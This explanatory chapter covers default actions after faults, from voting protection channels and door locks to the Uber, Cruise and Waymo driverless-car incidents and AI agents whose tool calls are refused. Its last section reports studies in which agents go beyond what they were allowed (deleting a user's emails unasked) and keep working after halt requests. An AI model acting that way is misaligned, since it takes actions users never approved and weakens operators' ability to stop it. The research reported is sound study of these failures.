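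### Redundancy and voting

The inverters tripped when they shouldn't have. A protection system can also fail to trip when it should, and adding channels to prevent one of these errors can easily make the other more likely.

Suppose a channel consists of a sensor and a circuit that can shut a machine down. The channel fails to trip in 1% of real emergencies, and it has a 1% chance of tripping falsely in any given month. A designer can combine several channels in different ways. For now, assume that they fail independently.

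| Channels that must call for a trip | Missed trip, per emergency | False trip, per month |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two of four | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

With "either of two", the system misses an emergency only if both channels miss it, so the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But a false signal from either channel stops the machine, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. With "two of three", an error needs at least two faulty channels, so the probability of either error is

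3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

"Either of two" misses only a third as many emergencies as "two of three", so it is safer if a false trip only wastes time. "Two of three" can be safer if false trips also cause accidents, because shutdowns and restarts put the machine under strain. Suppose a real emergency occurs once in ten years and one false trip in 1,000 causes an accident. Over ten years, "either of two" produces about 2.4 false trips and therefore 0.0024 expected accidents, plus 0.0001 from missed emergencies. For "two of three", the figures are 0.00004 and 0.0003. The totals are 0.0025 and 0.00034, which makes "two of three" about seven times safer.

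The more dangerous the stopped state is, the more a false shutdown matters. A burner can shut down when either of two channels signals a fault, because closing the fuel valve is safe. On an aircraft, a false shutdown of the flight controls would be as bad as the fault it was meant to prevent.

#### When channels fail together

All these figures depend on the independence assumption, which is often wrong. Channels may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a mistaken specification. A simple model uses a *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that affect every channel at once. If β is 10%, each channel has a 0.001 probability of a shared failure and 0.009 of an independent one. The probability of a missed trip is then roughly

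- 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.0011 for "either of two",
- 0.001 + 3 × 0.009² = 0.0012 for "two of three",
- 0.001 + 4 × 0.009³ = 0.0010 for "two of four".

The first figure is 11 times the result of the calculation that assumed independence, and the last is about 250 times. Adding more channels cannot bring the probability below 0.001. Voting still helps against false trips, whose probability falls from about 0.019 with "either of two" to 0.0012 with "two of three" if the same β applies to them.

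At Blue Cut, the common cause was a single fault acting on similar settings. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers in the investigators' data. If 26 plants each had an independent 1% chance of stopping at a given moment, the chance of all 26 stopping together would be 1 in 10⁵². Buying from ten manufacturers didn't make the plants independent, because the manufacturers had worked from the same standards.

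This problem is worse in software. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs, and Schildbach cites research which found that even separate teams writing the same program are likely to make the same mistakes. Fu and colleagues also consider three full channels too expensive for cars. They instead propose a main channel, a simpler one with its own sensors and network, and an emergency one that uses no sensors and only stops the vehicle. Different designs share fewer faults, though a wrong requirement can still affect all of them. A safety filter that relies on the same camera as the agent it supervises is also not an independent channel.

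### Deny by default and physical safety

In computer security, "fail-safe defaults" has a different meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use it for the principle that a system should refuse access unless somebody has explicitly permitted it. They argue that mistakes are more likely to be noticed under this rule. If an administrator forgets to put a nurse on the list of people who may open the storeroom, the nurse complains and the administrator corrects the list. If the system instead admits everyone who isn't on a list of banned people, forgetting to list a thief lets the thief in, and perhaps nobody finds out.

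This is a good rule for deciding whether an action should run, but it doesn't determine what the physical process does when the action is refused. Suppose a tank with a capacity of 10 cubic metres contains 8 and is filling at half a cubic metre per minute. An operator orders the inlet valve to close, but the system refuses because the operator's password expired that morning. The access control has worked as Saltzer and Schroeder recommend, but the valve stays open and the tank starts to overflow four minutes later.

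The two meanings conflict in electric door locks. The trade calls a lock that opens when the power fails *fail-safe* and one that stays shut *fail-secure*. If a fire cuts the power, a fail-safe lock lets people out but also lets anyone in, while a fail-secure lock protects the room's contents but may trap whoever is inside.

Treating entry and exit separately resolves the conflict for most doors. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. A mechanical bar on the inside can open such a door without power or permission, while the outside stays locked. An alarm discourages its use outside emergencies. A locked psychiatric ward can't use this solution because its lock is also meant to keep people in. Staff therefore have to be on hand to unlock the doors.

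The tank needs a similar exception, such as an emergency stop button that closes the valve without a login. Any visitor could then halt the plant, which is acceptable where the button leads to a passive safe state, as it does for a tank with its inlet closed. Giving every visitor a button that switches off a reactor's cooling pumps would be reckless.

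## Driverless cars: suppressing a command, stopping and pulling over

A car parked off the road with its brake on is safe without further control, but getting there from the middle of traffic takes working sensors and competent driving. Stopping in the lane is much quicker, but whether it is safe depends on what is around the car. In incidents involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo, three defaults went wrong: holding back the brakes, pulling over and standing still. There is no known evidence that any of these was a reinforcement-learning failure, but they are evidence about default actions because in each case engineers had decided in advance what the car would do when its normal plan no longer applied.

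### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state in which a vehicle should end up "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". At level 4 and above, the driving system has to reach this condition by itself, while at level 3 it can rely on a person to take over. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the condition doesn't have to be the one with the lowest risk, despite its name.

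The right way to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle might halt immediately if its forward lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, is damaged.

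Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, proposed ranking the places where a car might stop. His list runs from stopping in place or in an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. He adds that the ranking depends on circumstances. For instance, driving farther to reach a hospital is only worthwhile if someone in the car needs a doctor.

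Smith's second proposal deals with a loophole in J3016. Under the current definition, the minimal risk condition varies with what the driving system can still do, so a system that can only ever stop in its own lane meets the definition by stopping there. Smith calls this the *attainable* condition and distinguishes it from the *expected* condition, which is what a fully working driving system could have reached in the same vehicle on the same road.

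If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the attainable and expected conditions are both a stop in the lane, because no driving system could do better. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane, but the expected one is a stop on the shoulder. Smith would still count this as a failure of the driving system, even though the car may have done the best it could.

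Without this distinction, he argues, any system that reliably stops somewhere would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would disappear. He admits that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

### Why a car shouldn't always brake hard

A car can also cause a crash while it is stopping. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the front one brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 8 m/s², but still hits the front car at a speed difference of 12 metres per second. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² instead and the driver behind responds as before, the cars never get closer than 14 metres.

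Hard braking can also make the car lose its grip. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip, so a car braking as hard as it can has almost none left for steering around an obstacle. On ice, it may slide.

An emergency stop is therefore a good default only if the danger ahead is real and worse than the danger of being hit from behind. A driving system that brakes fully at every false alarm will eventually cause a rear-end collision.

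### What the 2026 rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

The first version, a UN Regulation, isn't in force yet. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The second version is a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country must either write it into its own law or explain why it won't.

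Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring of their cars on the road. They must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely on such evidence more than on pass-or-fail tests (quoted in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The UN texts use the weaker term *mitigated risk condition*. They specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance. Under that guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. These cover most of the options in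 Smith's ranking, but the guidance doesn't rank them.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records SAE's proposed guidance that a car leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe, legal place. SAE also noted a gap in the reporting rules, which in Smith's terms cover the attainable condition but not the expected one. A manufacturer has to report a car that fails to reach the mitigated risk condition. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE reads the text as not requiring a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe location, a term the regulation doesn't define, or comes into conflict with other road users on the way.

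### Uber in Tempe: one second without emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to metres per second.

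| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle, later alternating with unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
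| 1.5 | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object | Partly in the path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | Fully in the path; steering around it is no longer possible, and "action suppression" begins |
| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds, and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 17.4 m/s | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was.

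Uber defined an emergency as a collision the car could avoid only by braking harder than 7 m/s², or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during this time. The delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. Rear-end collisions were a realistic concern, since Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the preceding 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. That figure doesn't show how many of the 25 followed sudden braking.

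When the one-second suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It travelled about 19 metres during that second, slowing slightly, presumably because it was already preparing for a right turn. The suppression was therefore a no-op in which the car continued with its existing plan.

After the one-second delay, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. Removing only the delay would therefore have made the alert and gradual slowdown start earlier, but the car still wouldn't have made an emergency stop.

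The braking limits mattered too. A rough calculation from the speeds in the table suggests that if the car had reached 7 m/s² of braking the instant the suppression began, it would have hit the woman at about 8 metres per second instead of about 17. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 14.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could have done better, but Uber had switched it off because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritise one system's brake commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, the impact speed was below 4.5 metres per second. The simulation assumed ideal sensors,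 but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard car of the same model either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

#### What the safety board blamed

The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

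The board lists several contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board doesn't list action suppression, and it accepts that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms.

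It criticises Uber for combining the suppression with the rule against braking in an unavoidable crash, which left fewer layers of protection. It concludes that the rule against braking increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later dropped both the suppression and the rule, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

Uber's design relied on the operator as its backup policy, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Even if she had been watching the road, she would have had to notice the emergency on her own.

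### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 8.3 metres per second, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath.

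About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 3.4 metres per second.

The car stopped only because its software detected that one of its wheels was slipping. The slip came from the woman's body resisting the car's movement, which the software did not recognise. The car slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. If the software had not detected the slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

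Koopman analyses the engineering report that Cruise commissioned on the crash, together with a legal report. The engineers found no hardware or software failure. The car partly blocked the lidar's view of the area close to it, which contributed to the wrong classification, and a mapping error contributed to the decision to move. But the left side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

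The engineers also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. The comparison is damning, especially in a report that Cruise paid for. The driver wouldn't need to know that somebody was under the car, only that the car had hit something whose position was unclear.

Staying still was the safer choice here and would have caused little disruption. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. They had seen, on slightly delayed video, the woman land on the bonnet. If the car had waited for them, it would have blocked a traffic lane for a few more seconds, or for as long as the rescue took. When the fire service and police arrived, they asked Cruise's staff to keep the car where it was.

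Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after it detects any collision. He also argues that the car shouldn't move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He suspects that Cruise's designers chose to have the car move quickly after a collision because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

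A simple ranking of stopping places leaves out the risk of moving between them. It would have favoured Cruise's manoeuvre, since the kerb is normally safer than an active lane. Smith's expected condition handles this case better, because it allows a car to stay in its lane if the surroundings prevent it from leaving. A person under the car is a good reason to stay, but the software can act on that only if it allows for the possibility.

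According to the engineering report, the car would also have stopped in time to avoid hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Instead it sped up slightly and sent its first braking command about half a second later. The dragging was a separate harm, which a different default after the crash would have prevented.

### Waymo in San Francisco: many cars stopping at once

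In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that the requests formed a backlog, and waiting cars blocked streets. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The 7,000 crossings suggest that most cars coped, but the figure doesn't show how many got stuck or for how long. If only 1% of that number had ended in a long wait, about 70 junctions would have been obstructed.

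For a single car, waiting for confirmation is a cautious default because the car is standing still, an answer normally arrives soon, and other drivers can go around it. But a waiting car uses the remote staff and the road, which all the cars share.

Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests per minute. On a normal evening, five requests arrive per minute and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 30 per minute, the backlog grows by ten cars every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are stopped at junctions, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer.

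Blocked streets then make the problem worse. Cars that can't get past have to take another route, which may lead them to more dark signals and more requests. Fire engines can get stuck in the same traffic, and delays to them matter more during a power cut. As with the solar inverters at Blue Cut, testing a single unit wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Dropping the confirmation would remove the backlog but also the protection at junctions where the car's own decision is wrong. A time limit would be a better compromise. If no answer arrives within, say, 20 seconds, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if its own checks pass, or pull over out of the lane if they don't. The operator could also watch the queue and stop sending cars into the affected area before the queue grows too long.

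#### Rules for disruption

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and that local officials can set electronic boundaries to limit access to an area during an emergency. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

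An electronic boundary could have kept more cars from entering the blacked-out part of the city, but it wouldn't have moved those already waiting there. The 30-second rule covers calls from the emergency services, so it doesn't help a car waiting for confirmation unless somebody calls about it.

The draft UN Regulation also has a rule against unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that the rule still permits ordinary interactions, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn. In each example, one car briefly holds up others. But a fleet can cause unreasonable disruption even if no single car waits unreasonably long, so a regulator would have to count stopped cars across the whole area.

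### Comparing the three defaults

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software assessed the situation | A bicycle in the car's path, possibly a false alarm | A side impact | A dark signal that needed confirmation |
| What the car did | Held back emergency braking for one second, then planned to slow gradually | Stopped, then pulled over almost immediately | Waited for a remote employee |
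| What would have done better | Brake moderately during the check, then fully if the hazard remains | Stay still until a person has checked | Wait for a limited time, then cross with care or leave the lane |

The suggested default for Uber, moderate braking, might not have saved the woman's life, because the software recognised the emergency so late. But it would take some speed off before a real collision, and if the alarm was false, the earlier example with two cars suggests that a driver following one second behind could cope with the braking.

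No fixed rule would have been right in all three cases. Staying put would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, which happened as Cruise's car tried to get out of the lane. Waymo's cars did stay put at the junctions, where getting out of the lane would have helped.

The defaults also stayed safe for very different lengths of time. Cruise's car could have stayed still for as long as the rescuers needed, but it moved after a twentieth of a second. A Waymo car could wait safely for a short while, until the queue behind it became the bigger problem. Uber's car had 22 metres left and travelled 19 of them while its software checked whether the alarm was real.

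## Software agents: refused tool calls and half-finished tasks

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a harness, a program that gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command on a server. The two then take turns:

1. The model reads the task, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far, and writes its next piece of text.
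2. If this text contains a tool call (a tool's name and its arguments, in an agreed format), the harness sends the call to the tool.
3. The harness adds the tool's reply to the text, and the model reads it on the next turn.

A tool call is the agent's action, and the tool's reply is its observation. A full action mask requires a list of all valid calls, but nobody can write that list in advance because an argument can be almost any text. A harness can prevent the model from writing malformed calls, but a well-formed call can still name a record that no longer exists.

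When a call fails, the usual default is to skip the turn and return an error message to the model, which can then try something else.

*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) describes Life-Harness, which checks each call before the tool receives it. It corrects mistakes that can only mean one thing, blocks calls that are certain to fail, and sends the model a message when it blocks one. It also detects repeated invalid calls and prompts the model to recover. Xu and colleagues developed it with one small model and then tested it on 18 models in eight environments, where it improved results in 132 of the 144 combinations of model and environment. Blocking accounts for only part of this improvement, because Life-Harness also gives the model better tool descriptions and advice drawn from earlier tasks.

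### What a malformed call costs in training

Many training programs are less forgiving. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated applications such as shops, calendars and payment services. Each has its own database and about 35 tools. The agent first requests the list of tools, then calls them one at a time.

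After every step, a validator checks whether the agent has called a tool that doesn't exist, sent arguments in the wrong form or broken one of a few other rules. If so, the run ends and that step earns −1. If the server fails, the run also ends, but the reward is 0, because the simulation may be at fault. A run that ends normally earns 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

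With the penalty, format errors soon became rare, and the average run took about 27% less time. Without it, more than 20% of the agent's steps still had format errors after 50 training updates, and task completion levelled off below 40%. Penalties mostly failed in the strategy game described earlier because a random order almost never reached a usable unit, but a language model already writes well-formed calls much of the time, so it has plenty of successes to learn from.

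However, one of the validator's rules requires an agent that takes more than one turn to make at least one successful call after listing the tools, presumably to stop agents from giving up early to avoid the penalty. But an agent that reads the list, finds no suitable tool and says so also appears to break the rule, even if that is the right answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their format reward penalises refusals, and suggest that this explains a weakness on one benchmark's hallucination tests. Their 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 76.4 to 70.8 on these tests after training, while its overall score rose from 53.8 to 65.9. The 4-billion and 14-billion models hardly changed on the same tests, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

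Ending the run also gives the agent no practice at recovering from a malformed call. In a simulation, the program restores the database afterwards, so it doesn't matter what the agent left unfinished, but a real database keeps any changes the agent made before the mistake.

If training continues after a failed call, the algorithm must estimate which calls contributed to the result. In GRPO, a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored against the group's average. Every call in an attempt gets the same score, so training reinforces the failed calls in a successful attempt along with the useful ones.

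*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a second comparison, between actions that start from the same state. A failed call often leaves the state unchanged, so it is grouped with the next call. Suppose an agent makes a failed call and then the right one, which finishes the task and earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the right call has a return of 1 and the failed one 0.95. If a third action in the group comes from an attempt that never succeeded, its return is 0 and the group's average is 0.65. The right call then scores +0.35 and the failed one +0.30 (before an optional scaling step). Because the failed call's score is positive, training still reinforces it, only slightly less than the right call. The same weak signal slowed DQN down when rejected actions silently did nothing.

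### Repeated calls and loops

A failed call wastes one step, but an agent that keeps repeating it can waste all its steps. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, studied this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Any impossible action gets the reply "Nothing happens." One agent that had to cool a mug picked it up, then kept trying to go to the place where it already was until it ran out of steps.

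The remedy is a small penalty, one fortieth of the reward for success, whenever the environment's reply repeats an earlier one from the same episode. The agent's first invalid action incurs no penalty because the reply "Nothing happens." is new. Every later invalid action incurs the penalty, even if it is a different action.

Dupty and colleagues compared their agent with one they had trained using Feng and colleagues' method. Repeated actions fell from 45.31% of steps with Feng and colleagues' method to 11.53% with their own, invalid actions fell from 4.08% to 2.79%, and the average episode fell from about 32 steps to 22. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, repeated actions fell only from 43.25% to 40.83%.

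The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty. A second experiment isolated it by training two agents with PPO for 100 updates, with identical settings except for the penalty, and testing them on 128 household episodes.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Steps with a repeated reply | 59.3% | 37.0% |
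| Valid actions | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Invalid actions followed by a valid one | 47.2% | 59.9% |

The gains were similar in rooms the agents hadn't seen in training. But each setting had only one training run, and the model had only 1.5 billion parameters. A fully trained agent also had less to gain. In a separate test, 97.4% of the penalised agent's actions were valid, compared with 98.0% for the agent trained with the earlier method. So the penalty seems to teach agents to stop repeating a mistake more than to avoid making it in the first place.

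The method assumes that a failed action changes nothing and that nothing else changes while the agent waits. This is true in ALFWorld but not in an office. If an agent has asked for approval and checks the request every ten minutes, it should expect to read "pending" several times. The penalty would discourage it from waiting, and it might try other calls instead.

### Four responses to a denied request

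An agent may still lack permission for a call that is well formed and possible. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) built an access-control system that denies calls by default. It works out which permissions each call needs, subtracts those the user has granted, and refuses the call if any remain. For example, if a user lets an agent read the July calendar and the agent requests all events from 15 July to 5 August, the system refuses the whole call because the agent lacks permission to read the August events.

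The agent gets an error message that describes the denied access. What it does next depends on which of four modes the user has chosen.

| Mode | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to do the task without the protected resource, or asks how to proceed |
| Infer | A language model works out which permission is missing, and the user approves or rejects it |
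| YOLO | A language model works out the permission and grants it, and the agent retries until the call succeeds |

In the calendar example, the agent might respond to Skip by suggesting a date in July. Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure modes, as long as the user writes the permissions by hand. Infer is more convenient, but somebody could manipulate the language model into proposing too broad a permission, which a busy user might approve without reading. YOLO offers no security beyond a log of what the agent did. A refusal in this mode only delays the call, so YOLO is suitable for experiments or where a later audit is enough.

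The mode is part of the agent's written instructions, so the agent could ignore it. In the first three modes this does little damage, because the system still refuses the call.

For agents that use a web browser, the system hides any part of a page that the agent has no permission to use. This is close to action masking, since the agent never sees the buttons it must not press. It also has the same weakness, because an agent that has only worked with those buttons hidden may not have learned to avoid them.

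### Agents that could continue but shouldn't

Access control covers only the restrictions that somebody has written down. If a restriction is missing, whether the action is taken depends on whether the agent holds back by itself.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with a notice that a server shows when an agent connects. The notice says that automated access is prohibited and asks AI agents to disconnect and tell their operator, but it doesn't block anything. The agents had valid credentials and the harmless task of checking free disk space. In half of the tests with the notice, the agent's instructions also claimed that the owner had authorised the check.

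| Agent | Stopped, no claim of authorisation | Stopped, with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Without the notice, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always completed the task, so the notice was what stopped them. GPT-4o's rate of stopping fell from 100% to 20% when the instructions claimed authorisation, which Munirathinam calls arguably correct if the operator really has it. Claude Code gave more weight to the server's notice than to a claim it couldn't check. Either choice can be wrong, because the owner may have made an exception to a general notice, or the claim may be false. An agent can avoid guessing by asking its operator.

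These percentages are rough because each cell had only two to five trials. A larger experiment, with 20 trials per model and no claim of authorisation, gave lower figures. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always stopped, but GPT-4o stopped in 75% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task was harder. In another experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried out a routine server check and received a request to halt after their first or second command. Neither model stopped in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task. They never mentioned the request when it was part of a command's output, and when it came as a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but finished the task first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been the least likely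 to stop at the start, halted in 16 of 20 trials, so a model's behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured restraint on a much larger scale. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself.

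The test system leaves the forbidden action technically possible because, if the action were blocked, nobody could tell an agent that respects the limit from one that is stopped by it. The agent can always complete the task without the forbidden action, and it can contact a simulated user at any time.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The researchers suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their instructions.

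The tasks come from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the 19.2% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. Comparing agents that consulted the user before completing the task with those that didn't is probably more useful. The first group overstepped in 14.0% of runs, which is still high given that they had somebody to ask, and the second in 21.6%. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often when the limit is obvious.

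### A refusal halfway through a task

A refused tool call changes nothing. If the system refuses the first call of a task, everything stays as it was before the task began, but if it refuses a later one, the effects of the earlier calls remain.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to move 12,000 appointment records from an old database to a new one in batches of 1,000. For each batch, the agent copies the records to a temporary file, deletes them from the old database and writes them to the new one. In the fifth batch, the deletion succeeds, but the new database refuses the write because the agent's permission expired at midnight.

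The new database now holds 4,000 records and the old one 7,000. The other 1,000 exist only in the temporary file, which the harness deletes when the session ends. If the refusal had come one call earlier, every record would still have been in one of the databases, and the agent could have stopped safely.

| Response | What happens to the 1,000 records | What the response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | They are lost when the session ends | Nothing |
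| Roll back | The old database cancels the deletion | A deletion that isn't final yet |
| Compensate | The agent writes them back to the old database | An intact copy and permission to create records there |
| Ask a person | They stay in the temporary file until the answer comes | Somebody who answers before the session ends |

#### Rolling back

Databases can group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Until the program commits the transaction, the database can discard the changes. This is the cleanest solution where it is available. In the example, the deletion could no longer be discarded, because the old database had already committed it when the new one refused the write.

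#### Compensating

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, but it rarely restores everything. The 1,000 restored records may get new reference numbers, which would break links from other systems. If the deletion also sent patients a cancellation message, restoring the records doesn't retract it, so the hospital has to send a second message.

The agent may also lack permission to compensate for a step it has taken. Sharma and Grossman describe a common scheme in which "write" permission covers changing and deleting records, while "create" is a separate permission. This is sensible for many tasks, but an agent with only "write" permission can delete an appointment and can't put it back. Anyone who permits an agent to take a step that is hard to reverse should therefore consider also permitting the action needed to repair it.

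#### Stopping or asking

Asking a person is the right way to get the missing permission, but the agent has to check that waiting for an answer is safe, as it would for any other idle period. Suppose it asks at two in the morning, when the records may be safe in the temporary file for an hour. If the session ends after 30 minutes and the administrator arrives at eight, asking has the same result as stopping.

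The agent should write the 1,000 records back to the old database, check that they have arrived, and then stop and ask. Munirathinam similarly proposes that an agent asked to halt should complete only the smallest step that leaves things in a safe state, and then report what it did.

This rule needs limits, because an agent trying to finish its task could treat many actions as necessary for a safe state. The operator can avoid this by deciding in advance which clean-up steps are allowed. These steps then serve as a backup policy, which the operator can test before the migration starts.

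Stopping the agent by force makes this harder. Munirathinam also tested an interceptor, a part of the harness that ends the agent's loop as soon as a halt request appears. It stopped all 120 runs, whereas the agents stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120. The test used a mock task, so an abrupt stop did no damage. In the migration, the same interceptor would leave 1,000 records in the temporary file, so it would need to run the clean-up steps itself before ending the session.

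#### When the outcome is unclear

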